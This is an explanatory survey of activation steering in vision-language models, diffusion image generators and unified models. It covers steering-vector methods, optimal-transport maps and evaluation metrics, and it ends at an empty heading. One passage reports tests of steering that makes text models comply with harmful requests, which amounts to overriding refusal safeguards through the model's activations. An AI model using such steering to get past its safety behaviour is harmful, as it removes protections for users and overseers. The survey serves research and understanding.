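# Steering vision-language and image generation models through their internal activations, and when it is reliable

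## Vision-language models, image generators and the activations inside them

Activation steering changes what a trained neural network produces by altering its activations, the numbers it computes while it runs, without changing its weights, the parameters set during training. Usually this means adding one vector to the network's internal state. The vector represents a concept such as happiness or a behaviour such as refusing a request. Researchers developed much of the technique on language models and have since applied it to vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, to image generators, and to unified multimodal models, which do both.

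Most current models of all these kinds contain a transformer, which works on a sequence of tokens, such as pieces of words or patches of an image. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the token's activation. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector that came in, so each token has a running total, the residual stream, that passes through the whole network. Part of each layer, called attention, mixes information between tokens. Because the layers only add to the stream, anyone with the weights can add a vector too, and all later layers will process it along with the rest.

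### From a picture to an answer

A vision-language model usually has three parts. A vision encoder cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a vector. A projector, a small network, converts those vectors to the width the language model uses. The language model then processes the converted patches and the words of the question as one sequence and produces the answer token by token.

The open model LLaVA is built this way. Its first version, in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), took its encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, and used a single matrix as the projector. In LLaVA-1.5, according to *X-LLaVA* (2024), the encoder produces 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each, and the projector converts each vector to 5,120 numbers. The 7-billion-parameter version, which *OnceSelect* (2026) uses, has a two-layer projector and a language model that works with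 vectors of 4,096 numbers.

In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) write that the language model processes the patches "exactly as if they were token embeddings", the vectors that represent words at the model's input. They connected GLM-5.2, a text-only language model with 743 billion parameters, to a 400-million-parameter image encoder and trained only the 50-million-parameter projector between them. The combined system scored 56.8% on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions about images, compared with 42.3% without the images.

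Their measurements inside the language model also bear on steering. At the input, the average image token and the average text token point in nearly unrelated directions: their cosine similarity is 0.02, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. The similarity rises to 0.46 by layer 12 and 0.91 by layer 77. Yet a simple linear classifier can already tell object from background in the projector's output, with a score of 0.96 where 0.5 is chance, and the 78 layers of the language model add at most 0.03 to that. So the image tokens carry the concept from the start, but in a region of their own, and there is no guarantee that a vector computed from words will do the same job there. (Lee and colleagues kept the language model frozen. Most vision-language models train the parts together, and their geometry may differ.)

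Researchers can steer a vision-language model in the encoder, at the projector's output or in the layers of the language model. Like earlier methods, *SteerVLM* (Siyakumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) intervenes only in the language model, after the projector.

### From a prompt to a picture

A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise. During training, the network receives images with random noise mixed in and learns to predict the noise. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise, removes part of the noise it predicts, and repeats this step on the result.

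Most recent systems use a variant called flow matching. The noisy image at noise level t is x_t = (1 − t)x_0 + tε, where x_0 is the clean image and ε is the noise. The network learns to predict the velocity ε − x_0, which points from image to noise, and generation follows it backwards in steps from t = 1 to t = 0. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026) used 40 steps with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open image generator. Some models need only one to four.

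Running a large network over every pixel many times takes a lot of computation. To reduce this, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, trained a separate autoencoder that compresses an image into a smaller grid, called the latent. The denoising happens entirely on that grid, and the autoencoder's decoder then turns the final latent into pixels in a single pass.

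Their denoising network was a U-Net, which uses convolutional layers to shrink the grid to a coarse version and then expand it again. The prompt enters the network through cross-attention. A text encoder turns the prompt into a set of vectors, from which the network computes keys K and values V. Each location in the image supplies a query Q, and the layer outputs softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V, where d is the width of the keys. The layer thus compares each location's query with every text token's key and gives that location a weighted average of the values, with most weight on the tokens that match best. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) places these layers at three resolutions of the U-Net. *Generative Models* (2026) explains that the residual blocks between the attention layers add a vector that encodes the current noise level.

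*Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (2022) showed that diffusion models don't need a U-Net. A diffusion transformer cuts the latent into patches and processes them as tokens, each with its own residual stream. *i1* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that most leading text-to-image systems now have this design, and groups them by how text enters the network. Some keep cross-attention. Single-stream models join text and image tokens into one sequence and process both with the same weights, while dual-stream models also join them but use separate weights for each type. The choice affects quality. In a controlled comparison on rendering long text, the cross-attention version scored 0.211 and the dual-stream version 0.439. It also affects which activations can be steered, because in single-stream and dual-stream models the prompt's tokens have their own activations inside the denoising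 network, alongside those of the image patches. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX encode text with both CLIP and the language model T5, while Qwen-Image takes its text vectors from a whole vision-language model, as *DiTailed* (2026) notes.

One could intervene in many places. FLUX.1, an open diffusion transformer, has 57 blocks, and for a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image it works on 4,096 patches, each a vector of 3,072 numbers. In *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026) ran one version for four steps, which produces more than 900,000 patch activations per image. Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) point out in *DreamReader* that one could also intervene on the text encoder, the latent and the decoder.

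Nearly every image generator also relies on classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. In training, the prompt is at random times missing, so that one network learns to predict both with and without it. In generation the network runs twice per step, once with the prompt and once with an empty one, and the sampler combines the two predictions:

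v = v_empty + w(v_prompt − v_empty)

At w = 0 the prompt has no effect, and at w = 1 the formula returns the ordinary prediction. Values above 1 exaggerate the difference the prompt makes, which can improve the match with the prompt but reduces diversity, as *A Tutorial on Diffusion Theory* (2026) explains. Ho and Salimans define w as one less than the value used here. FLUX.1-dev was trained to reproduce the effect of guidance in one pass.

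### Models that do both

A unified multimodal model generates text and images. The label covers rather different machines. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) distinguishes three:

- Autoregressive models, such as Chameleon and Liquid, turn images into discrete tokens and predict text and image tokens one after another with a single transformer.
- In deep fusion, as in BAGEL, one transformer processes both kinds, but the image comes out through diffusion.
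- In shallow fusion, as in OmniGen2 and Qwen-Image, a vision-language model hands its activations to a separate diffusion transformer.

That last definition counts some ordinary image generators with a strong text encoder as unified. *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition that includes only models that generate text and images with the same weights. One can add the same vector at the same layer during both text and image generation only in such models.

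### The steering equation

The basic intervention is

h′ = h + αv

where h is an activation, v the steering vector and α the steering strength. Suppose activations had only two numbers, with h = (2, 1), v = (0.6, 0.8) and α = 3. Then αv = (1.8, 2.4) and h′ = (3.8, 3.4). The vector v has length 1, so α is the distance moved. Measured along v, the activation goes from 2 to 5; measured at right angles to v, it stays exactly where it was. With α = −3 it would move the same distance the other way.

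A real activation has thousands of numbers, and the formula doesn't specify which layers, tokens and denoising steps to change or, most importantly, how to obtain v. Most often, v is the average difference between activations with the concept and without it. Butt and colleagues observe that most steering methods for image generators use this same update with a fixed v. *SteerVLM* instead uses a small trained network to compute a new adjustment for each token from the current activation and a pair of prompts, one for the desired behaviour and one for its opposite.

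Adding a fixed vector makes sense only if the concept corresponds to a direction. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 11 new papers using the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025. Many of these papers justify their tools by assuming the hypothesis is true. The strong version, that networks represent all features as directions, is false, because language models represent the days of the week in a circle. The weak version, that networks represent some features as directions, is nearly impossible to disprove, because researchers can always exclude a feature afterwards if it doesn't fit.

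A testable claim concerns one feature, in one model, at one layer, on one dataset. The choice of feature alone can decide the outcome. In a small transformer trained on moves of the board game Othello, linear classifiers were right 62–75% of the time when distinguishing black stones from white, but 99% of the time when distinguishing "my stone" from "your stone". *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise concludes that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses rather than a single one. The version relevant to steering, which *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) states as an inequality, is that the attribute is more probable given h + αv than given h.

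All of this concerns text models. Even for those, the proofs apply to the last layer, whereas experiments find the clearest directions and the strongest steering in the middle layers. For image generation, Butt and colleagues found that in FLUX.1 the stages between two extremes of a visual concept, such as straight and coily hair, lie off the straight line between them. Moving along a direction that identifies a concept may therefore not change its degree smoothly.

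### How steering differs from prompting, training and guidance

A prompt changes only the network's input. Siyakumar and colleagues argue that prompting becomes less effective when a model must combine a picture with text, and that changing activations directly can work better. They cite a 2023 study by Turner and colleagues for this, but that study tested only text models.

Fine-tuning changes the weights. A popular economical form, LoRA, leaves the original weight matrix W in place and trains a small addition ΔW. Meral and colleagues set out the difference from steering in one line of algebra. For a token with input z, the new layer computes

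(W + ΔW)z = Wz + ΔWz

and the added term ΔWz is different for every token and every prompt. A steering vector adds the same thing everywhere. The two meet in the simplest possible LoRA, where ΔW = baᵀ for two vectors a and b: it adds the fixed direction b, multiplied by a number, aᵀz, that depends on the input.

In practice, that dependence matters less than one might think. Meral and colleagues studied six image generators that others had further trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded pictures that scored highly for legible text, correct composition or human preference. They added fixed vectors, the same for all prompts and tokens, to the output of every block in the untuned models. This recovered 90.0–96.3% of the gain in reward. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium needed 188 vectors, with 1.5% of the parameters of the LoRA they replaced. Controls that intervened at other points, through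 a fixed addition to the prompt or a higher guidance scale, achieved less than 30% of the vectors' gain.

This is strong evidence that constant shifts can have large effects, but these vectors were optimised to match the tuned model's predictions, and they act at every block at once. Steering with one direction for one concept at one layer is much weaker.

Guidance, like steering, has an adjustable strength, but it combines two finished predictions, one made with the prompt and one without, and does not change the activations inside either pass. If steering changes the prediction with the prompt, guidance multiplies that change by w, and it multiplies any change to the prediction without the prompt by 1 − w. At w = 5, these factors are 5 and −4, so a shift that changes both predictions equally keeps its original size, while one that acts only on the pass with the prompt becomes five times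 as large. A steering strength reported for an image generator therefore means little unless one also knows the guidance scale and which passes received the vector.

### From word vectors to multimodal models

The idea that directions can represent concepts predates all these systems. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues reported that in a language model's word vectors, king minus queen roughly equals man minus woman. Doubts about reliability also arose early. GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, solved 75% of such analogies on one test but under 30% on a larger one, according to the survey by Lee and colleagues.

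Researchers first found directions for steering images in generative adversarial networks (GANs), the leading image generators before diffusion models. A GAN turns a random latent vector into a picture in a single pass, and moving that vector along a fixed direction can change one property of the picture. Zeng and colleagues cite work on controlling GANs from 2019 onwards. A diffusion model works in many steps and has no such obvious place to intervene, but in 2023 Kwon and colleagues found one at the narrowest point of the U-Net, where scaling a single vector gradually changes an attribute of the image.

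Steering developed in parallel in language models. In 2019 and 2022, Subramani and colleagues looked for vectors that steer a text model's output, and in 2023 Turner and colleagues steered with the difference between activations on contrasting prompts. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge inside Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model began to bring up the bridge in its answers. The contrasting-prompt method then spread to image generators, and later to vision-language and unified models. It is still less common for images, partly because it is much harder to make two images that differ in only one respect than two such sentences.

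### Four questions about reliability

"Steering works" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them settles little about the others.

Zeng and colleagues tested whether steering moved the output of three unified models towards each of eight concepts. Steering worked well for emotion and age, but a vector for left versus right had moderate success only on images in one model and almost no effect elsewhere.

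Steering can change attributes it wasn't meant to change. In the same study, a vector computed from English and French sentences added mansard roofs and Art Nouveau posters to generated pictures. It also made the people in them look more feminine, although nothing in the sentences suggested this.

Prakash and colleagues trained an intervention to add spectacles to pictures, using about 1,000 pairs of prompts with and without spectacles, then tested whether it worked on a few prompts they had held back. It worked for the lion Simba when applied in the early, shrinking part of the U-Net, but did best for Jack Sparrow in the late, expanding part. It was unreliable in other cases.

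The hardest of the four questions is whether we can know beforehand that steering will work. In their survey, Lee and colleagues found no explanation for why a feature forms a direction in one combination of model, layer and data but not in another. Checking that a classifier can detect the concept in the activations is not enough, because a network can carry information that its later layers never use.

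## How a steering direction is computed

Nearly every method for finding a steering vector starts from two sets of inputs, one with the concept and one without it. Researchers run the model on both sets, record the activations at some layer, and use them to derive a rule for changing new activations. The rule may be a single vector, a formula for each coordinate or a small trained network. Each method makes its own assumptions about the two sets of activations, and fails when those assumptions are false.

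### Difference in means

Take N contrastive pairs, and let h_i⁺ be the activation for the input with the concept in pair i and h_i⁻ the activation for its partner. The steering vector is

v = (1/N) Σ_i (h_i⁺ − h_i⁻)

A model computes one activation per token, so researchers must first reduce each input to a single vector. Zeng and colleagues used the last token's activation for text, where their paired sentences differ, and averaged over all image tokens for images. Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, used the last token's activation even though their pairs were images. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026), which contrasts pictures such as a blue banana and a yellow one, averages over every token position.

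Zeng's and Deng's groups both used 100 pairs. Zeng's group rescaled v to length 1, so that a given strength moves an activation the same distance for every concept. Deng's group instead kept v's original length and set α = 1, which moves an activation by exactly the average gap between the two sets.

The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, so changing which pictures are paired would leave v unchanged. Pairing helps only because it balances the two sets. If every happy chef has a sad counterpart, whatever the model computes for chefs cancels out. If the happy pictures show more beaches than the sad ones, v will partly represent beaches, and more data with the same imbalance won't fix this. Difference in means assumes that only the concept differs on average between the two sets, and that the same shift works for every input.

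### Making pairs that differ in one respect

Sentence pairs that differ in only one property are easy to write. Zeng and colleagues had a language model list 100 subjects and put each into a template, giving sentences such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". Image pairs like this are harder to make, because two photographs of the same person usually differ in light, pose and framing as well as expression, and a property such as chaos is spread over many objects in a scene.

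Image-editing models can now avoid this problem. Zeng and colleagues generated a neutral picture and had an editing model change it in opposite directions, for instance to make the person happier and sadder. They instructed the model to keep the subject, pose, framing and background the same. Both pictures are edits, so any trace that editing always leaves should cancel too. The edits were less reliable for size, depth and left-right position, so the team used other editing models for these. They inspected all the pairs and regenerated those that had failed, which were fewer than 5%. Left-right position proved very hard to steer even with vectors from the text pairs, so bad image pairs can't be the whole reason.

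Deng and colleagues took their images from existing collections. They built 10,000 pairs for objects from two datasets of edited images, and used an already paired dataset for 22 visual styles. For emotions and 20 abstract concepts, they used separate photographs rather than edited pairs, taken from an emotion dataset and a stock-photo site. Differences in how well these categories respond to steering may therefore partly reflect how closely the paired images match.

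*Line of Sight* (2025) computes 50 vectors, each from two randomly chosen classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, instead of from minimal pairs. Accidental differences between the photographs average out, but anything typical of one class stays in the vector. The results can still be fairly clean. When the researchers steered a picture of hay bales towards "pizza", the model described a picnic but kept the outdoor setting.

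Another method keeps the image fixed and varies the text. *Referring Multiple Regions with Large Multimodal Models via Contextual Latent Steering* (2026) collects captions in which a model confused the objects it had to describe, pairs each with a corrected version, and takes the difference between their last-token activations. Because the image is identical in both runs, this method suits a behaviour, such as describing the right object, better than a visual property. For image generators, researchers usually vary the prompt, which gives minimal pairs of prompts, though the resulting pictures may differ anywhere.

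### Principal components and probes

Instead of averaging the paired differences d_i = h_i⁺ − h_i⁻, one can look for the direction along which they are largest. The leading principal component is the vector u of length 1 that maximises

Σ_i (u·d_i)²

If all the differences point roughly the same way, u is close to their average, but otherwise it can be very different. Suppose the first coordinate represents the concept and the second represents brightness, which was not controlled for in the pairs, and that four pairs give the differences (1, 4), (1, −4), (1, 4) and (1, −4). Their mean is (1, 0), which is the concept alone. The squares add up to 4 along the first coordinate and 64 along the second, so the principal component is (0, 1), which is brightness alone. The method assumes that the concept causes the largest differences. It also doesn't determine the sign of u, because u and −u fit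 equally well. Standard software first subtracts the mean from the differences, which removes the part they have in common.

A linear probe is a classifier that estimates the probability of the concept as

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

The weights w are perpendicular to the boundary between the classes and can serve as a steering vector. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix Σ, the best weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹(m_b − m_a), where m_a and m_b are the mean activations without and with the concept. A probe therefore favours coordinates with little noise. Suppose the concept shifts two uncorrelated coordinates by 1 each, and their variances are 1 and 0.01. Difference in means gives (1, 1), but the probe gives a multiple of (1, 100) and steers almost entirely with the second coordinate. This weighting is right for detecting the concept, but it works for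 steering only if later layers use the second coordinate. The probe's weights also depend on the training settings, because with thousands of coordinates and a few hundred examples, many boundaries separate the classes perfectly.

*Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2024) compared probe directions with differences in means on text models. On a multiple-choice test of truthfulness, Llama3-8B scored 25.5% without steering, 30.1% with a probe direction and 32.9% with differences in means. Each method was applied to the type of layer where it did best, so the difference between their scores may partly reflect the layer type.

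Different methods can also find different directions that both work. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) compares its vectors for adding a smile and an anime style with vectors from a method that uses a sparse autoencoder (a network that splits activations into learned features). The cosine similarities were close to zero, about what you'd expect from random vectors. So a low similarity to another method's vector doesn't prove that a vector is wrong.

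### Matching whole distributions

Adding a vector moves every activation by the same amount. If the activations with the concept are more tightly bunched than those without it, the shifted ones will have the right mean but too wide a spread. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues found that activations for toxic and non-toxic sentences had unequal spreads in a text model. Their method, Activation Transport, therefore tries to match the whole distribution using optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least movement. Earlier in 2024, Singh and colleagues had derived a steering map that matches the covariance as well as the mean.

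For a single coordinate z, the cheapest way to do this keeps the values in order: the lowest tenth of the source becomes the lowest tenth of the target, and so on. In symbols,

T(z) = Q_b(F_a(z))

where F_a(z) is the share of source values below z, and Q_b(p) is the value below which a share p of the target lies. Suppose both distributions are normal, with means m_a and m_b and standard deviations s_a and s_b. If Φ is the standard normal distribution function, then F_a(z) = Φ((z − m_a)/s_a) and Q_b(p) = m_b + s_b Φ⁻¹(p). Put the first into the second, and Φ⁻¹ cancels Φ:

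T(z) = m_b + (s_b / s_a)(z − m_a)

A value one standard deviation above the source mean thus lands one standard deviation above the target mean. With m_a = 2, s_a = 1, m_b = 5 and s_b = 0.5, the point 3 goes to 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5. A plain mean shift adds 3, giving 6, which is two standard deviations above the target mean. About 16% of source values lie above 3, but only about 2% of target values lie above 6. The mean shift moves a source value of 4 to 7, which is four standard deviations above the target mean, where there are almost no target values.

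This overshooting matters because the later layers were trained on activations in the usual range and are not guaranteed to behave sensibly outside it. The output may lose fluency or content even as the concept gets stronger. If s_a = s_b, the formula reduces to z + (m_b − m_a), so difference in means is the optimal map when the two distributions have the same shape and spread.

In practice, Rodríguez and colleagues fit a straight line by least squares instead of estimating the standard deviations. They sort both samples and match the values by rank, smallest with smallest, so the samples need not come in pairs. The slope is Σãb̃ / Σã², where ã and b̃ are the sorted values minus their means. (The formula in the paper has b̃² in the denominator, which doesn't minimise the stated error.) They fit each coordinate separately, which ignores correlations. They go through the layers in order, recomputing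 the activations each time with the earlier layers already steered. The strength λ blends the old value with the new one, as (1 − λ)z + λT(z), so at λ = 0.5 the point 3 in the example goes to 4.25.

On text models, correcting the spread sometimes didn't help. Toxic continuations from Gemma2-2B fell from 4.17% to 0.56% with the full map and to 0.54% with the mean shift. But correcting the spread did make the best steering strength easier to predict. For steering the model to write about a given concept, the full map worked best near λ = 1, as the theory predicts, and the mean shift worked best near λ = 2.5.

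They then used Activation Transport to steer two image generators, a four-step version of Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX.1-schnell. The source set was 2,048 ordinary captions, and the target set was the same captions with words added for a style, such as cyberpunk or watercolour. With Stable Diffusion XL at λ = 1, the share of pictures that a CLIP classifier assigned to the style rose from about 12% to about 95%, and the pictures kept about 80% of their similarity to the original prompt. Probe directions could also induce styles, but their best strength varied by generator (2 for one and 1 for the other), and they tended to distort the content. The difference between the methods was larger for prompts that ask for something to be absent, such as a pink elephant, which generators often draw anyway. Activation Transport reduced the unwanted object, while the probe direction did so only at strengths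 that destroyed the rest of the picture.

The method did much worse on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a vision-language model. When Siyakumar and colleagues applied it there, it sometimes produced undefined numbers or degenerate answers, which they attributed to the difficulty of fitting the maps on multimodal data. They were testing a rival method of their own, with 150 examples per topic.

### Training all layers together

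Activation Transport fits each map to its own layer, without regard to what happens further on. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, blame this for its poor results on new inputs. Their method, LinEAS, also uses one scale and one shift per coordinate, but trains those of all layers together. It minimises

L = Σ_ℓ (1/n) Σ_j ‖sort(U_ℓj) − sort(V_ℓj)‖²

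where U_ℓj holds the values of coordinate j at layer ℓ for n source inputs in the steered model, and V_ℓj holds those for n target inputs in the unsteered one. Gradient descent adjusts all the scales and shifts at once, so the training of an early map takes account of its effects on every later layer. An optional penalty pulls most scales to 1 and most shifts to 0, which leaves those coordinates alone.

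Trained on 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences, LinEAS reduced toxic continuations from Gemma2-2B from 4.00% to 0.73%, compared with 1.60% for Activation Transport. On DeepSeek-7B the two methods performed equally well. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, using the penalty could leave about 99% of the coordinates unchanged with little loss of effect. LinEAS also makes it easier to combine concepts. Applying its maps for two concepts, such as "elephant" and "night", one after the other produced sentences containing both 19% of the time, compared with 1.3% for Activation Transport and 17% for asking in the prompt. For a single concept, though, Activation Transport was slightly stronger, and it took 16 seconds to train, compared with 564 for LinEAS.

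The results above are all for text. For images, Rodríguez and colleagues used DMD2, which generates an image in a single denoising step. The automatic score for similarity to the style was 0.30 with LinEAS and 0.29 with Activation Transport. Ten people compared pictures from these two methods and a probe direction, and they chose LinEAS 63% of the time, so the automatic score evidently left out much of what they saw.

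### Optimising for the output

The methods so far match activations in the expectation that the output will follow. One can also freeze the model, write down the desired answer y to an input x, and search for the vector that makes this answer most probable, by minimising

L(v) = −Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1); v)

with gradient descent. Meral and colleagues found the vectors that reproduced the effects of reinforcement learning in a similar way, with a tuned model's predictions as the target. This approach makes no assumption about the shape of the activations. But it requires examples of the desired output, and the optimiser may find a vector that produces those examples without capturing the concept.

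Siyakumar and colleagues trained SteerVLM's network this way. It has 0.14% as many parameters as the vision-language model and runs after the attention step in every layer, using the same weights each time. It first compresses the activations to an eighth of their width. An attention network then computes a change by comparing the current activation with the activation the model would have had without steering and with the activations for the desired prompt and its opposite. A second network, the gate, multiplies each coordinate of this change by a number between 0 and 1. Without the gate, the method scored 0 in the team's own test.

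For the training data, GPT-4o wrote pairs of opposed statements, such as "Bright colors are energizing" and "Bright colors are overwhelming". Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a large vision-language model, then wrote descriptions and stories that reflected one statement or the other, for pictures from a sample of 61,391.

SteerVLM was tested on LLaVA-1.5-7B with statements that were not in the training data. On five pairs of statements, with 20 examples each, a judge model gave it an average score of 0.71 out of 1. Difference in means, the best of the older methods, scored 0.57, and Activation Transport scored 0.47. In a larger test with 384 examples, SteerVLM scored 0.78 and ordinary prompting scored 0.57. SteerVLM also raised accuracy from 84.5% to 86.4% on questions about which objects a picture contains.

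The comparison between SteerVLM and older methods is uneven. SteerVLM trained on a large set of the kind of answers the test called for, while the other methods had 150 examples for each pair of statements. The paper also names two different judge models, one of which, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, wrote SteerVLM's training answers. Blind ratings by people avoid the problem with the judge, but they covered only two of the five pairs and showed a smaller gap, with SteerVLM scoring 7.1 out of 10 and difference in means scoring 6.2.

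### Several vectors for one concept

Toxic comments include threats, insults and obscenities. If these occupy separate regions of the activation space, the average shift may not suit any of them. Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, therefore compute many shifts and mix them according to the input. Their method, CHaRS, works in four steps:

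1. Sort the source activations into K clusters with centres a_i, and the target activations into K clusters with centres b_j.
2. Use optimal transport to decide what share P_ij of the source to send from cluster i to cluster j, with a preference for clusters that are close together.
3. Compute the shift b_j − a_i for each pair of clusters.
4. For a new activation x, add the weighted average of these shifts, with weights proportional to P_ij exp(−‖x − a_i‖² / 2σ²). The width σ determines how strongly the nearest clusters dominate.

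The clusters need no paired data. On FLUX.1-dev, 44 people compared pictures steered with CHaRS and with Activation Transport, and judged that CHaRS matched the style better in 54% of cases for cyberpunk and 79% for sketches. Abdullaev and colleagues also tested how well CHaRS and difference in means get text models to comply with harmful requests. CHaRS did better on all seven models, but by only one to seven of the 104 test prompts.

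Makarov (2026), in *One Vector or Many?*, proves a result that helps explain small gains. Let p_i be the share of source activations in cluster i, and D_i the average shift that the transport plan assigns to that cluster. Then, whatever the plan,

Σ_i p_i D_i = m_b − m_a

The plan empties every source cluster and fills every target cluster, so the starting points average to the source mean and the end points to the target mean. CHaRS can therefore differ from difference in means only where the weights for an activation differ from the cluster sizes. With the released code's settings for reducing toxicity, the weights hardly differ from the cluster sizes, and the average shift was within 3% of the difference in means.

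Makarov ran eight tests on two text models with 2 billion parameters each and found CHaRS equivalent to a plain mean shift, within 10% for toxicity and 2% for a measure of fluency. A variant with 32 clusters that relied mainly on the nearest ones did better, leaving 37–39% less toxicity than difference in means on one model and 51–61% less on the other at high strength. But an almost constant vector built from the same clusters left about 30% less toxicity, so much of the gain may come from a better single direction. Whether CHaRS beats a mean shift on images is an open question, because Abdullaev and colleagues compared it only with Activation Transport there.

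### When the two classes share a mean

Suppose the concept is a strong colour tint, and one coordinate runs from blue to orange. Neutral pictures have values near 0, while tinted ones have −3 or +3, equally often. Both classes have a mean of 0, so the difference in means is zero, however many pairs one collects. A logistic probe also fails because its best weights are zero when the class means are equal, even though a rule with two thresholds would separate the classes perfectly.

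The principal component of the paired differences finds the right axis, because the differences are about ±3. But adding it turns neutral pictures orange and removes the tint from blue ones. Activation Transport stretches the values away from 0, which is the right kind of change, but a value close to 0 ends up in the gap between blue and orange. Using several clusters can handle the case if each activation is shifted according to its nearest cluster. But if the weights stay close to the cluster sizes, the shifts cancel, by Makarov's identity. A vector optimised on the output could still work by turning every picture orange.

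With real data the two means are never exactly equal, so difference in means gives a short vector made mostly of noise. Once rescaled to length 1, it looks like any other steering vector, so it helps to check its length before rescaling.

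## How steerability is measured

Researchers judge a steering vector by its effect on the output. The simplest measure is the success rate, the share of outputs that show the intended concept. But this rate depends on who decides whether the concept is there, on the steering strength, and on whether broken outputs count. Researchers also use many other measures, and a vector can do well on one and badly on another.

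### Multiple-choice answers

Multiple-choice questions need no judge. Before a language model chooses a token, it computes a score for every possible token, called a logit. If y⁺ is the answer that shows the behaviour and y⁻ is the other answer, the logit difference

m = logit(y⁺) − logit(y⁻)

is positive when the model prefers y⁺. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, steered two text models at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, averaged m over the questions at each strength and fitted a straight line. They call the slope of this line the steerability. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, used the same measure on six newer text models.

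Suppose m is −5 at strength −1, −4 at 0 and −3 at 1. The slope is 1, so the vector moves m in the intended direction, but the model still gives the unwanted answer at all three strengths. Doubling the length of v also roughly doubles the slope.

An average slope can hide opposite effects. If half the questions have a slope of 3 and the other half have a slope of −1, the average is 1, the same as if every question had a slope of 1. In several of the 40 datasets that Tan and colleagues tested, steering pushed the model away from the target on almost half the questions. Part of the variation depended on whether the target answer was labelled A or B, even though the researchers had balanced the labels when computing the vectors.

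The logit difference also measures only two tokens. Zeng and colleagues computed a vector from pictures taken from high and low camera positions, and added it while a unified model completed the sentence "The shot was taken from". The probability of "below" rose from 3.7% to 12.8%, and that of "above" fell from 21.1% to 4.7%. The logit difference, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, therefore changed sign, from −1.7 to 1.0. But the most probable next word was a function word at every steering strength, and the vector hardly changed the model's free text.

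### Free text and its judges

For free text, most studies use another language model as the judge. Zeng and colleagues showed their judge a steered and an unsteered output in random order and asked, for example, which was happier. The concept rate is the share of 20 prompts on which the judge picked the right output. The judge was told to answer "tie" unless the difference was obvious, and a tie counts as a failure, so useless vectors score near 0. They chose at random whether to ask for the happier or the sadder output, so that a judge that only recognised steered outputs by their flaws would be right half the time. A rate of 0.5 could therefore come from guessing.

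Their judge had to ignore quality, so they scored quality separately. Averaged over the three models, the concept rate for text peaked at 40% of the strength range. Fluency had already fallen to about three quarters of its normal level at that point, and it collapsed at higher strengths. Images were more robust. At 60% of the range, the concept rate had reached over 90% of its maximum and the pictures kept about 90% of their coherence.

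Studies combine the two scores in different ways. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026), a study of text models, averages a concept score and a coherence score. A fluent, unsteered answer that lacks the concept can then score the same as gibberish full of the concept. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), also on text models, has the judge sort answers into normal, related to the concept, and corrupted, so gibberish doesn't count as a success. *Line of Sight* keeps the scores separate and plots them against each other for the vision-language model LLaVA-Next, which shows how much coherence is lost with each gain in steering.

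A judge can be wrong, and its errors may favour one method, so researchers need to compare it with people. Zeng and colleagues collected three human reviews for each of 320 pairs of outputs. Agreement between the judge and the majority, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.62. Kappa is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement one would expect by chance. If the three possible answers were equally common, p_e would be 1/3, and a kappa of 0.62 would mean that judge and people agreed on about 75% of pairs. That is good enough to tell a strong vector from a useless one, but not to rank two vectors a few points apart. The 320 pairs also include only 40 for each concept, so the judge could be poor at one concept without much effect on kappa.

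*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* reports 94% agreement, but with a single annotator. For *Line of Sight*, people chose the more grammatical of two answers and the most relevant of four class labels, and their choices correlated strongly with the judge's scores. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) had to revise the judge's instructions for the concept "evil" in text models, and concludes that results depend on prompting the judge carefully. Comparing several judge models, as *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* does, helps catch such problems, but it won't reveal errors that all the judges share.

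### Similarity between pictures and text

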